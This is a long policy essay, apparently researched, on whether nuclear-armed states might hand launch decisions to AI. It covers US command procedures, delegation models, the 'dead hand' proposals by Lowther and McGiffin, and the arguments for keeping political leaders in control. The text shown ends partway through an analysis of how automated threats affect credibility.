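# Whether AI Could Be Given the Nuclear Launch Decision, and Why Political Leaders Would Keep Final Authority

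## How a nuclear launch is decided and what delegating it to AI would mean

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and in each a person or small body at the top of the state holds launch authority, the recognised right to order the use of those weapons. Lin (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that in every publicly known arrangement, the national leader or leaders decide and a human chain of command carries the order to the launchers. Progress in AI, and missiles that leave a leader only minutes to respond, have raised the question of whether some state will hand the decision to a machine. Some people expect leaders to refuse, in Pakistan as much as in the United States. Others think that short warning times, or the wish to make a threat of retaliation believable, will push a state towards automatic launch. Others expect leaders to keep the decision in name while software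 determines most of what they know and which options they consider.

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, people, procedures and communication links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and pass orders to its nuclear forces. The American version comprises perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to estimates in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. This section describes the American procedure because the United States has by far the fullest public record.

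### From detection to firing

Suppose another state fires ballistic missiles at the United States. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, to Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces, and to the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon. In *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle (2025) reconstructs what happens next from public documents and interviews with former officials.

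Computers already do much of the sorting at the detection stage. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, recounts that by the 1970s American warning satellites could automatically pick out a missile plume from the background. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes today's early-warning systems as semi-automated. Machine learning, the kind of AI that derives its rules from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, might sort better. Hays describes work on telling real threats from space debris and reflected sunlight, and US Missile Defense Agency experiments in tracking missiles through clutter.

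When sensors pick up a possible attack, people have to assess whether it is real. Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command tell their commanders how confident they are, and they look for agreement between two independent kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar. An AI could combine the sensor data and estimate the probability of an attack, but some errors can't be detected from that data. In November 1979, a training tape ended up in a live American warning computer and set off a false alarm. Lin argues that an AI integrating the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape supplies the same data a real attack would.

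If confidence is high enough, officers open a conference call to consult, bringing in more and more senior people until they reach the president. In a massive surprise attack, they would add the president immediately. The head of Strategic Command would probably brief the strike options. Once the president wants to discuss using nuclear weapons, the call becomes a formal decision conference. Planners can draw up a small new option on the spot, but a strike with hundreds of weapons against new objectives takes too long to plan, partly because lawyers review even hurried plans. Software could speed up that planning. Hays also imagines something like a war game, run in near real time, that would model how the adversary might react to each American move.

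The president alone decides whether to launch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), the president does not need the agreement of military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule the order. A military aide carries the prepared options in a briefcase called the "football", and a former aide compared the simplified list to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president may also choose none of the options and wait for the incoming missiles to land. Analysts put the time for all this at under ten minutes. An AI would assist someone at every earlier step, but at this one it would replace the president. Lin calls that use of AI absurd on its face and says no serious proposal for it has emerged. That depends on what counts as serious, since arguments for an automatic retaliatory system have appeared in print.

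Next, the command center authenticates the caller. The president carries a card, known as the "biscuit", with a code that proves the caller is the president. The code does not fire missiles, though many people believe it does. AI might help to spot irregularities in such checks, but Congress was wary enough of the idea to state in the defense authorization act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the validation of messages from command authorities.

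The command center then turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. It can send the message within about a minute, over several routes at once, including very low frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. The plausible job for AI here is to detect jamming or a cyberattack and reroute messages faster than an operator could.

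Finally, the crews take sealed codes from a safe and compare them with the codes in the message. Five two-officer crews oversee each squadron of fifty silo missiles, and the missiles launch if any two crews turn their keys, so six officers could refuse without stopping the launch. Silo missiles can leave within about two minutes of the order and submarine missiles within about fifteen, and nobody can recall them after launch. Hays is cautious about using AI at the firing stage because the coded locks on the weapons deliberately slow the process to leave room for human oversight, and software tuned for speed would work against that.

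The crews check that an order is genuine, but as Knight-Boyle points out, they cannot judge whether it is wise or even lawful, because they know almost nothing about why it was given. A machine that could produce a valid launch message would therefore not have to fire the weapons itself. Human crews would do so, believing the president had given the order, even though no person had decided to launch.

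A president who wants to use nuclear weapons first, with no attack under way, sends the order down the same route. But the pressure to decide within minutes applies only when responding to an attack. With no missiles in the air, the officers who receive the order have time to ask questions and call in advisers.

Other states assign these steps to different people. Russia requires the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff to act together, according to *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux 2023). Pakistan gives the decision to a committee, the National Command Authority. Few states can afford sensors and links like the American ones, and *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (Narang 2019) mentions rumours that North Korea once relied on its mobile phone network.

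### Always and never

Every nuclear command system must ensure that the weapons always work when the leadership orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and that they never go off by accident or without authorisation. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma, because almost anything a state does to meet one requirement makes the other harder to meet.

Coded locks stop an officer from firing a weapon on his own initiative, but they also leave the weapon useless if an attack destroys the capital before anybody can send the code. Pre-delegation gives subordinates permission in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. This removes the enemy's hope of winning by killing the leadership, but it also takes away layers of approval that guard against a mistaken or rogue launch.

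Feaver and Geers (2017), in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons far more tightly than other arms. They also explain why pre-delegation is so uncomfortable. A commander who must be able to act when all communication with the leadership is lost needs to hold everything that a legitimate order requires, and can therefore make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone further down the chain of command.

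Their reasoning also applies to machines. A state would build an automatic launch system for an emergency in which its leaders might be unable to send a launch code, so a system that had to wait for that code would fail when it was needed. It would have to hold the means of launch beforehand, and preventing an accidental or unauthorized launch would then depend on the quality of its software and sensors and on keeping intruders out of both.

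The dilemma rests on a difference between authority, the recognised right to order a launch, and the physical ability to carry one out. Mian writes in *Commanding and Controlling Nuclear Weapons* that, ideally, a unit holding a weapon should be physically unable to fire it without approval from above ("cannot"), rather than just forbidden to ("may not"). Practice often falls short of this. Narang notes that a British Trident submarine carries all the information its crew needs to launch, so it relies on discipline and procedure to prevent an unauthorised launch.

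Where a state keeps ability tightly at the top, analysts speak of assertive control. If the leadership falls silent, the force fails safe: nothing happens. Where a state passes ability down to the people who hold the weapons, they speak of delegative control, and the force can "fail deadly", meaning that it can still fire with the leadership gone. Narang thinks this pair of labels misleads when people treat it as fixed, because every state must hand over the ability to fire at some point before a weapon can fly. What differs is when. Arceneaux sorts states on that basis:

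- Under delegative control, military units have usable weapons in peacetime, with few or no technical locks.
- Under conditional control, the leadership holds everything centrally in peacetime and releases it early in a crisis. Arceneaux puts Russia and North Korea here, and Narang's account of Pakistan fits the same description.
- Under assertive control, the leadership lets go only late in a crisis, and often stores warheads apart from missiles until then. China is the main example.

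Arceneaux regards assertive control as the approach least likely to turn a crisis into a nuclear war. However, a state that adopts it accepts a greater chance that an enemy's first strike will leave it unable to retaliate.

### Launch on warning and the second strike

How much time pressure a leader faces depends on what the state could lose by waiting. Launch on warning means firing after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. A state might choose this because its missiles in known silos might not survive the attack, but the warning may be false, and the state would then start a nuclear war by mistake. Hays distinguishes launch on warning from launch under attack, which waits for the first nuclear explosions, and from riding out the attack, which means absorbing all of it before responding. Other writers use "launch under attack" more loosely, for any launch before most of the enemy's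 warheads arrive. American planners keep elements of all three options and do not reveal which they favour.

A state can wait before deciding whether to launch if it has a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that are likely to survive an attack and can be used to retaliate afterwards. Missile submarines are the standard example because an enemy would have to find them before it could destroy them. Lin observes that a country that gave up its vulnerable silo missiles would face less risk from false warnings because it would have no weapons it needed to fire quickly.

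Arceneaux stresses that weak command systems undermine second-strike forces that look secure on paper, because even if the weapons survive, someone must be alive and connected to give the order. Fear of losing the weapons favours launch on warning. Adding submarines does little to address the fear of losing leaders and their links to the forces. A leader with that fear will consider pre-delegation or a "dead hand", a system meant to guarantee retaliation if the leadership is killed or cut off.

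### A ladder of delegation

"Giving AI the launch decision" can mean several quite different arrangements. In rough order of how much the leadership gives away, they are:

1. **AI filters sensor data.** A program discards a flash of sunlight on cloud before an operator ever looks at it.
2. **AI assesses whether an attack is real.** A system combines satellite and radar tracks and tells a commander that an attack is 95 per cent likely.
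3. **AI recommends a response.** Software ranks the strike options for the president, with a forecast of the enemy's reaction to each.
4. **Subordinate people hold conditional permission.** In the 1950s President Eisenhower authorised American commanders to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances when there was no time for him to decide.
5. **A machine launches on preset conditions.** Leaders switch a system on during a crisis, and it fires if it registers nuclear explosions on home soil and loses all contact with the capital.
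6. **A machine judges freely whether to launch.** An AI with the warning data, the intelligence and the codes weighs the situation and fires or holds back, with no rule fixed in advance.

Only the last two rungs of the ladder, a machine that fires on preset conditions and a machine that judges freely, would let an AI decide to launch. When AI filters, assesses or recommends, a person still decides, even if that person comes to depend heavily on the software. Conditional permission involves no AI. It is on the ladder because it shows leaders handing over the decision in advance, though still to a person, who can hesitate.

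The two highest levels of delegation differ in who decides whether to launch. At one, leaders decide in advance which conditions would trigger a launch, and the machine only checks whether those conditions are met. The leaders can also turn the system off as long as they are alive and can reach the switch. Fairly simple electronics could do this without machine learning, and the usual precedent, the Soviet Perimeter system, dates from the Cold War. At the other level, the machine makes the judgment itself, and it is only at this level that an AI's ability to reason about war matters.

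Military interest is currently mostly in the first three rungs. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and would keep a human in the loop, meaning that nothing fires unless a person decides to fire it. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, nonetheless finds no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Taken literally, that finding is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony, which Shanahan himself quotes, or with the work on warning data that Hays describes. It is more defensible as a statement about what states have openly fielded. Lin agrees on that point, saying that the public does not know how any particular country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear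 command.

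## The case that political leaders will keep the decision

Specialists who expect political leaders to keep the launch decision give five reasons. Leaders keep their thresholds for nuclear use vague, so there is no rule to program into an AI. A leader who hands over the decision creates a power he doesn't control. Nobody can undo a mistaken launch. Leaders want to be able to back down until the last moment. And someone has to be legally and publicly accountable for a launch.

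These reasons are independent, so if one fails in some country the others may still hold. AI with better judgment would weaken the arguments about vague thresholds and mistakes, but it would do little to change a leader's fear of losing control, his wish to be able to back down, or the need to hold someone accountable.

### Vague thresholds

The decision to use nuclear weapons is a political judgment about what a state cannot bear to lose, and leaders often avoid defining that in advance. Pakistan, for example, has declared no official doctrine for nuclear use since its tests in 1998. *Pakistan's Nuclear Use Doctrine* (Tasleem, 2016) reports officials' explanation that an enemy who knew Pakistan's thresholds for using nuclear weapons could look for gaps between them. *Pakistan's Ambiguous Nuclear Doctrine* (Narejo, Khan and Khan, 2024), a paper from Pakistan's National Defence University,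 describes the vagueness as a way to avoid war.

The nearest thing to a list of Pakistan's thresholds for using nuclear weapons comes from Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai, a former head of the Strategic Plans Division, the military-run secretariat that manages the arsenal. His four thresholds are the loss of a large part of the country's territory, the destruction of a large part of its land or air forces, economic strangulation, and large-scale internal subversion. According to an article in South Asian Voices, an online magazine on the region's security, nobody has defined these thresholds, and they might drop during a war. In May 2024 Kidwai told a seminar in Islamabad that Pakistan "does not have a No First Use policy", the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. A machine that took over the whole decision would therefore have to handle first use as well as retaliation.

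A programmer who tried to turn Kidwai's list into conditions would need details that no official has given in public, such as how many weeks of blockade amount to strangulation and whether a foreign loan resets the count. The list also includes internal subversion, which no sensor measures.

Secrecy alone doesn't rule out a program, though, because a government could write exact conditions into classified software and still keep India guessing. The argument works only if the leaders themselves are undecided or want to stay free to change their minds. There is some sign of this in Pakistan, where Tasleem found that public debate rarely touches on how to contain or end a nuclear war, although she cautions that the lack of a published doctrine doesn't mean there is none.

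Some triggers are narrow and physical, such as nuclear explosions at home combined with silence from the capital. Vagueness therefore protects human control over first use much better than human control over retaliation. It also doesn't stop an AI that can weigh a messy situation without fixed rules. Today's language models will readily produce an answer when asked whether a blockade amounts to strangulation, so a leader needs another reason to refuse to let one decide.

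Pakistan's newer weapons may also push its leaders to be more exact about when to use nuclear weapons. Tasleem expects that the short-range Nasr missile, which Pakistan built to deter a limited Indian attack, and future weapons at sea may require the leadership to delegate control to commanders. Those commanders would need instructions that set out the conditions for use, and these could serve as a first draft of the conditions for a machine.

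### Control over the arsenal

A ruler who lets a machine launch nuclear weapons has created something that can act without him. Rulers faced this problem earlier with soldiers, and *Guarding the Guardians* (Feaver, 1992) studied it in the United States. A machine has no ambition to rule, but whoever controls the people who maintain it, update it and supply its data might be able to fire the arsenal or disable it. That is a good reason for a ruler not to build such a machine in a country where officers have seized power before.

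Fear of a coup can also make automation attractive. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) suggested that a regime with this fear might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted agents could keep control of them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) adds that an autocrat may expect soldiers who secretly oppose him to refuse a launch order. He said in *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a Texas National Security Review interview about that article, that such rulers see an advantage in cutting "pesky, unreliable people" out of the chain of command.

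But this kind of automation replaces the crews and leaves the ruler in place. It would remove people who might refuse a reckless order, which is a serious danger, and give one person firmer control over the final decision. Horowitz himself describes it as centralisation. It makes subordinates less likely to act as a check, but it is hardly evidence against the prediction that leaders will keep the decision.

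A distrustful ruler has a stronger motive to give up the decision itself if he expects to die before he can make it. He must then leave it to someone or something else, and he may trust his officers least of all. The nuclear command specialist Bruce Blair (2014) writes that Soviet leaders in the Cold War would not copy the American practice of pre-delegation because it was intolerable in a political culture of control from the top. In desperation, he writes, they built a "dead hand" that "automated retaliation". Scholars disagree about how automatic it was. If Blair is right, the same distrust that had kept the decision in Moscow also led Soviet leaders to prefer a machine to a general.

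So a ruler who wants control will keep the decision as long as he fears his rivals at home more than a strike that kills him, or has at least one person he trusts more than the machine. Neither condition is permanent. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, summarises Feaver's finding that states move "back and forth between delegative and assertive postures". These shifts depend partly on how much weight leaders give to urgency.

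### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A leader who waits can often still retaliate, but missiles launched by mistake cannot be called back. Suppose sensors report an attack that has probability *p* of being real. Let *W* be the harm from starting a nuclear war over a false alarm, and let *L* be the loss from waiting through a real attack, measured as the value of the weapons and options that the state loses by not firing in time. Launching at once makes sense only if *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, so *p* has to exceed *W* / (*W* + *L*). The leader must therefore be more than 99 per cent sure that the attack is real if the mistaken war would be a hundred times worse than the loss from waiting, but only about 67 per cent sure if it would be twice as bad.

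A secure second-strike force makes *L* small. It also removes much of the reason to use a machine, since the main advantage of a machine here is speed. The United States has such a force. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, US forces can withstand an initial attack, and the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack. Horowitz predicts that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. He names North Korea "or even Pakistan" among the states that might find automation more tempting.

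More states could be tempted to automate launch decisions. In the interview, Horowitz noted that Russia and China have worried for decades about an American strike on their leadership. If AI makes conventional weapons fast and accurate enough, he said, nearly every nuclear state except the United States might come to doubt that it could retaliate. He is sceptical that AI will expose hidden forces so easily. An attacker would have to track mobile launchers across a large country and hit them all before they moved, and underwater drones lack the power and communications to follow submarines reliably. But leaders may fear losing their ability to retaliate, and act on that fear, well before the technology justifies it.

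Better warning would also weaken this reason. If an AI made false alarms very rare, the probability *p* that an alarm was real would be close to one, and a leader would risk less by acting on the alarm at once.

### A way out until the last moment

The political scientist Dan Reiter has made the broadest argument that leaders will refuse to automate war. He is responding to the economist Thomas Schelling, who reasoned that a state could make a threat believable, even one that would be suicidal to carry out, by removing its own choice. Schelling called this tying one's hands, and a computer that launches automatically is the extreme case. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) argues that states avoid tying their hands because they would lose the ability to stay out of "the wrong war".

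His evidence is the record since 1945. Every alliance treaty he examined lets a member stay out of an ally's war without breaking the treaty. He finds no state that deliberately created a real risk of accidental war to frighten an opponent, and none that gave a computer the ability to start a war. *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls*, his chapter on the subject, applies that conclusion to the Soviet dead hand as well, and there he disagrees with Blair.

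Reiter accepts that tying hands can work, but he thinks leaders avoid it because a truly automatic threat would bind them. Proof that automatic launch deters better would therefore not refute him, since he expects leaders to give up the extra deterrence to keep their freedom. He allows that leaders may tie their hands in narrow circumstances, and then as loosely as they can.

Horowitz agrees that leaders of every kind want control because they want to be able to stop. He compares handing the decision to an AI to throwing out the steering wheel. He mentions that Reiter taught him as an undergraduate, so their views probably shouldn't be counted as two independent arguments.

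Reiter extends the argument to the 2025 clashes between India and Pakistan. In a short essay on his book, *Untied Hands* (2025), he writes that they "fizzled far short of war". He thinks the two sides didn't want escalation and had the means to prevent it. The example fits his theory, but we can't tell from the outcome how close the clashes came to war.

His theory is about decisions to go to war, so it applies less once an attack has landed. A leader whose cities have been hit can no longer stay out of a mistaken war, although he may still want to keep a limited exchange from growing. The wish to back down is also a strong argument against a machine that nobody can stop, but a weaker one if leaders can turn the machine off, because they still have a way out.

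### Someone to answer for the act

Soldiers and diplomats often defend human control in terms of responsibility. General Cotton said in his 2025 testimony that AI would remain "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". Pakistan warned the same year, in a submission to the United Nations on military AI, that commanders might shift blame onto an AI, which would complicate war crimes investigations.

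The need for accountability probably matters most in peacetime. Ministers have to approve an automatic launch system, lawyers have to review it and officers have to run it, and any of them can ask who will be responsible if it fires by mistake. After a nuclear war, there might be no court left to hold anyone responsible.

A government could answer the legal question by treating the person who switched the system on as the person who decided. That works reasonably well for a machine with preset conditions, because the person who armed it knew what would trigger it, but badly for an AI that judges freely, because nobody could have known what it would decide. Fear of blame can also make a leader want to hand over the decision. In its warning, Pakistan assumed that some people would be glad to say the computer did it, and a frightened head of government might be one of them. A ruler who faces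 no courts or elections also has little reason to worry about being held responsible.

### Pakistan's argument at the UN

In the 2025 submission, Pakistan also makes its own case for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons. It argues that nuclear deterrence "relies heavily on human rationality, perception, and political decision-making", and that AI could remove or greatly reduce these, raising the risk of automated or accidental escalation. Some states have publicly committed to human control over nuclear use, a principle Pakistan supports and urges every nuclear-armed state to endorse. Pakistan asked the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, to take up a commitment that AI will not replace human judgment in decisions to use nuclear weapons. It also proposed negotiating a ban on using AI to target nuclear command systems, as well as restraints on AI capabilities that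 could set off pre-emptive strikes.

Much of this argument depends on perception. India holds back partly because of what it believes Pakistan's leaders would do, and those leaders hold back partly because of how they interpret India's moves. Each side can signal, bluff and reassure the other, but neither could negotiate with a machine that runs on preset conditions. Schelling's reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion, that the threat deters best when there is nobody to negotiate with.

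Pakistani ministers and diplomats have repeated the position. Defence Minister Khawaja Asif told the Security Council in September 2025 that states should prohibit AI applications without "meaningful human control" and that human judgment must remain central in matters of war and peace (Arab News, *Pakistan urges UN governance of military AI*, 2025). Asif took a darker view than Reiter of that year's fighting with India, citing its autonomous munitions and high-speed cruise missiles as an example of the danger. A month later, Pakistan's delegation asked a General Assembly committee how an AI-driven command system would react to a high-speed missile, and how much room war at machine speed would leave for judgment or diplomacy. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (Ghalib, 2025), from the Institute of Strategic Studies Islamabad, calls a human in the loop crucial in nuclear deterrence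 and command.

These statements suit Pakistan's interests, which is a reason to believe them but also to read them carefully. India has stronger conventional forces, and limits on AI that helps to find and strike nuclear weapons would restrain India more. Pakistan has also abstained at the UN on a resolution about AI in nuclear command. In his 2024 speech, Kidwai said that emerging technologies would make their way "appropriately" into national security planning and would strengthen the nuclear programme. None of this contradicts the promise that a human will make the decision, but it leaves Pakistan free to use AI in most of the steps before it.

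### AI for planning but not for the decision

Several American supporters of human control want the same combination. One is Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. His *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* proposes that the Pentagon build models of Chinese decision-making, with profiles of individual leaders, and use them to predict how China would react to each American option.

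In Peters's hypothetical example, American conventional weapons destroy a naval base on Hainan island. The model might forecast a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance that China does nothing, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. A commander under orders to answer a Chinese nuclear strike could also ask the model which response was most likely to end the war. Peters would treat the forecasts as only one input, and he says people should never let AI choose the course of action or the targets. But he thinks it would be irresponsible not to use the models if they predict better than people do.

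In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin also argues on moral grounds for keeping AI out of the decision. He writes that wisdom, compassion and mercy have a part in decisions about nuclear use, and that people who feel no horror at nuclear war are probably the wrong ones to make them. He leaves open whether a computer could ever truly have such qualities.

Lin is much warier than Peters about forecasting. He considers an application less risky when people have time to review its output, when they can check that output against known facts, and when the rest of the system can work without it. Predicting which missile parts will fail meets those tests, and flagging worrying behaviour among nuclear weapons staff for a person to investigate more or less meets them too. Lin regards judging an enemy's intent as inherently risky and recommending action as a poor fit for AI, while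 Peters wants AI to do both. Lin has the stronger argument, because there is no record of nuclear wars against which anyone could check whether a forecast of 2 per cent should have been 20.

Horowitz responds by comparing the software with whoever did the job before. Tired or badly trained people make mistakes too, and software that spots a launch sooner could give a leader more time to think. He favours combining people and machines in early warning, and teaching operators where the software goes wrong. He would also like states to agree to keep a person in the launch decision.

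### Three kinds of state

The five reasons carry different weight in different political systems. In a secure democracy such as the United States, accountability and the ability to wait are the strongest. Legislators, courts and voters can object to an automatic system before anyone builds it, and missile submarines remove most of the need for one. Civilian control is a much greater concern there than coups. Blair, in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, sees the president's sole authority as a virtue because it supports civilian control, though he also wants changes to keep presidents from being rushed into retaliation. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* describes the arrangement as precarious, because a president may give way to military expertise. A democracy that trusts its officers can also delegate launch authority to them in advance, instead of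 giving it to a machine.

In a military-led state, the officers who would have to approve an automatic system are the ones who would lose power to it. Pakistan's army runs the arsenal from day to day, and its institutional motive to refuse may be stronger than any elected leader's. Its preference for vague nuclear thresholds is another reason to refuse. However, Pakistan can rely less on being able to wait before deciding to launch. Tasleem reports a fear there that India may become able to destroy the country's deterrent in a first strike, and the sea-based force that might calm that fear is still in development. Courts and voters also have less control over generals, who answer mainly to one another.

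A personal dictatorship is the hardest case for this view. While he lives, a dictator has every reason to keep the decision to himself. But his forces may be weak, he may distrust his officers, and he may expect any war to open with an attempt to kill him. A machine that acts only after his death leaves him in control while he is alive, and it may deter enemies from killing him if they believe it would launch. His main remaining reason to refuse it is that it might launch by mistake. Horowitz tells his listeners to worry about North Korea rather than the United States, but admits that he has no idea what North Korea thinks.

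## The case for automatic launch

Advocates of automatic launch want it to solve two problems. The first is that a surprise attack might kill the president or cut the links to the forces before anyone orders a response. A machine could ensure retaliation anyway. The second is that an enemy might not believe a threat that would be suicidal to carry out. A machine that would launch regardless of the consequences could make the threat believable. Missile submarines make retaliation much more certain, but they don't make a suicidal threat more believable, so even a state with an excellent second-strike force might be drawn to automation.

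### An American dead hand

The best-known proposal to guarantee retaliation by machine is *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, by the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019). They argue that new Russian and Chinese weapons are shrinking the time American leaders have to detect an attack, decide what to do and direct their forces. They worry most that an enemy might use stealthy cruise missiles, which fly low and can take roundabout routes past radar, to knock out important parts of the command network ahead of a larger attack. A president with six minutes at most might not manage to give an order.

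Lowther and McGiffin considered three remedies that need no automation. The United States could put missiles on roads and railways, so that more of them would survive a first strike. It could adopt a policy of striking first once intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place missiles close to Russia and China, so that leaders there faced equally short warning and had a reason to negotiate. They saw serious drawbacks in all three and offered a fourth option, a command system based on AI. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The AI would detect an attack, select the response the president had approved for it and direct forces to carry it out.

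They were more tentative than their title suggests. They wrote that the United States "may need" such a system and that AI "is no panacea", and they said they cared more about making people face the time problem than about which remedy the country chose. They also saw a technical obstacle, since a program cannot practise nuclear war over and over, as it can the board game Go.

Five years later they were much surer. Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, described how the system would work:

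1. Soon after the election, in peacetime, the president goes through a range of possible first strikes with advisers and chooses a response to each. Those choices go into the system.
2. In manual mode, software processes the warning data faster than the present system does. If an attack appears, it shows the president the response that best fits the earlier choices, and the president decides.
3. In a crisis, the president can switch the system to automatic mode and tell the adversary. The system then detects incoming weapons, matches the strike to the closest scenario and authorises the response.

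Several algorithms of different design would perform each AI task, and all would have to agree before the result was passed on. Otherwise, a person would have to step in. Lowther and McGiffin oppose using a general AI that could reason about anything, and want narrow tools for jobs such as judging whether a heat signature comes from a missile. They also complain, reasonably, that presidents don't take part in the regular nuclear exercises and would be making the decision for the first time in a real attack.

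People would therefore choose the responses, choose when to turn on automatic mode and settle disagreements between algorithms. But if the system is on automatic and the algorithms agree, nobody decides whether to fire. In *Strangelove redux*, a report for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Field (2019) described the original proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin say their design gives AI no decision-making authority. That is true of the choice of response, which the president would make, but not of the judgment that an attack is under way, which automatic mode would leave to software. An accidental war would start with a mistake in that judgment. On the ladder of delegation, the system is a machine that launches on preset conditions with some free judgment, because a real attack would never match a scenario exactly.

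The proposal's trigger makes it riskier than the name "dead hand" implies. The Soviet Perimeter system checked for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Lowther and McGiffin's system would respond to incoming weapons before any had exploded, so it amounts to launch on warning without a person who could refuse.

Requiring several algorithms to agree protects against a flaw in one of them, but much less against bad data that reaches them all. They would probably have agreed that the training tape behind the American false alarm in 1979 showed a real attack. The existing rule that both satellites and radar must detect an attack gives better protection, and Lowther and McGiffin want to keep that kind of redundancy. But radar detects the weapons that worry them most late or not at all, so the system would have to wait for a confirmation that might never come or act on weaker evidence. Faster computing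 would not help if the sensors missed the attack altogether.

### Replies to the retaliation argument

O'Brien (2019) replied within a month, in *Whither Skynet?*, that the new Russian weapons hadn't changed the nuclear balance. He wrote that the Avangard glide vehicle is slower over a long flight than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so leaders would have more warning, though they would know less about where it would land. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo threatens ports, but it can't reach Strategic Command in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast could hit Washington, but they could in the Cold War too. He thinks Russia built its new weapons to get past American missile defences.

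He also pointed out that some American missile submarines are always at sea, though that doesn't settle Lowther and McGiffin's worry about who would be left to give the order. He addressed that worry more directly with cheaper remedies, suggesting mobile command posts, backup infrastructure, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, which would allow hours to decide.

O'Brien suggests a letter of last resort. British prime ministers write these letters to the commanders of missile submarines, who open them only if an attack has destroyed the government at home. Like the choices that Lowther and McGiffin want a president to make after the election, the letter lets a leader decide in peacetime what should happen after his death. But a human commander reads it after the attack, with no incoming missile forcing him to act within minutes. For a state with submarines that can hide,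 the letter does most of what a dead hand would do without the danger of launching on a false alarm.

O'Brien also objects that the data would be unreliable. An enemy planning an attack has strong reasons to feed American sensors false information beforehand and to attack the sensors and communication links once the fighting starts, whereas both players in Go can see every stone on the board. He doubts that a program would cope with missing and misleading data better than people do, and thinks it might do far worse. Unreliable data is also a problem for the 2024 version's rule that a person steps in when algorithms disagree. The algorithms would be most likely to disagree during a real attack, with sensors failing, and the system would then depend on the people it was meant to replace.

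Critics of automation often cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a malfunction. According to a 2024 article in War on the Rocks, he was suspicious because the warning showed too few missiles and radar hadn't picked them up, and AI often lacks the understanding of context he used. Software could easily check whether radar confirmed a warning. His other reason is harder to turn into a rule because it depended on his idea of how the United States would start a nuclear war. A programmer could tell the system to ignore small attacks, but an enemy who learned of the rule could then launch a small one.

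Lowther and McGiffin seem to have had little influence on policy. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, suggested in 2021 that the United States promise not to let AI make nuclear decisions. He recalls in *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, that Defense Department staff found the idea odd because they couldn't see why anyone would give AI those decisions. McGuire insists on a human decision only for the first use of nuclear weapons. Once they have been used, he expects leaders to delegate many decisions, and AI might make some of the later launch decisions.

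That position is compatible with a dead hand that waits for nuclear explosions, but not with one that acts on warning, because a false warning would make the "retaliation" the first use of nuclear weapons. The introduction to the ChinaTalk interview also says that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States doesn't, which fits Horowitz's view that a state confident in its second strike has less reason to automate.

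### Threats that nobody can call off

The argument from credibility is based on Schelling's idea that one side in a conflict can gain an advantage by limiting its own choices. He compared the contest between two states that can destroy each other to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out his steering wheel wins, provided the other driver can still swerve.

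Other ways of making a nuclear threat believable, such as putting missiles on high alert or giving officers permission to fire, still depend on someone choosing to launch. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that automation makes the threat more believable because computers "do not care" how costly or irrational a launch would be unless someone programs them to.

A little arithmetic shows when this would work. Let *p* be the chance, in the target's eyes, that standing firm will bring a nuclear strike. Let *C* be the cost of the strike and *V* the value of standing firm. The target gives way if

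*p* × *C* > *V*, which is the same as *p* > *V* / *C*.

Suppose the strike would do the target 100 units of harm and standing firm is worth 20. The target then gives way if it puts the chance of a strike above a threshold of 20 per cent. If it thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that a human leader would carry out the threat, the expected harm from standing firm is 15, and it stands firm. If automation raises that chance to 27 per cent, the expected harm is 27, and it gives way. Automation can therefore change the target's decision without making a strike likely, as long as it pushes the perceived chance past the threshold. A rise of the same size from 2 to 14 per cent would not change the decision, because the chance would still be below the threshold, and neither would a rise from 40 to 52, because the target would already have given way.

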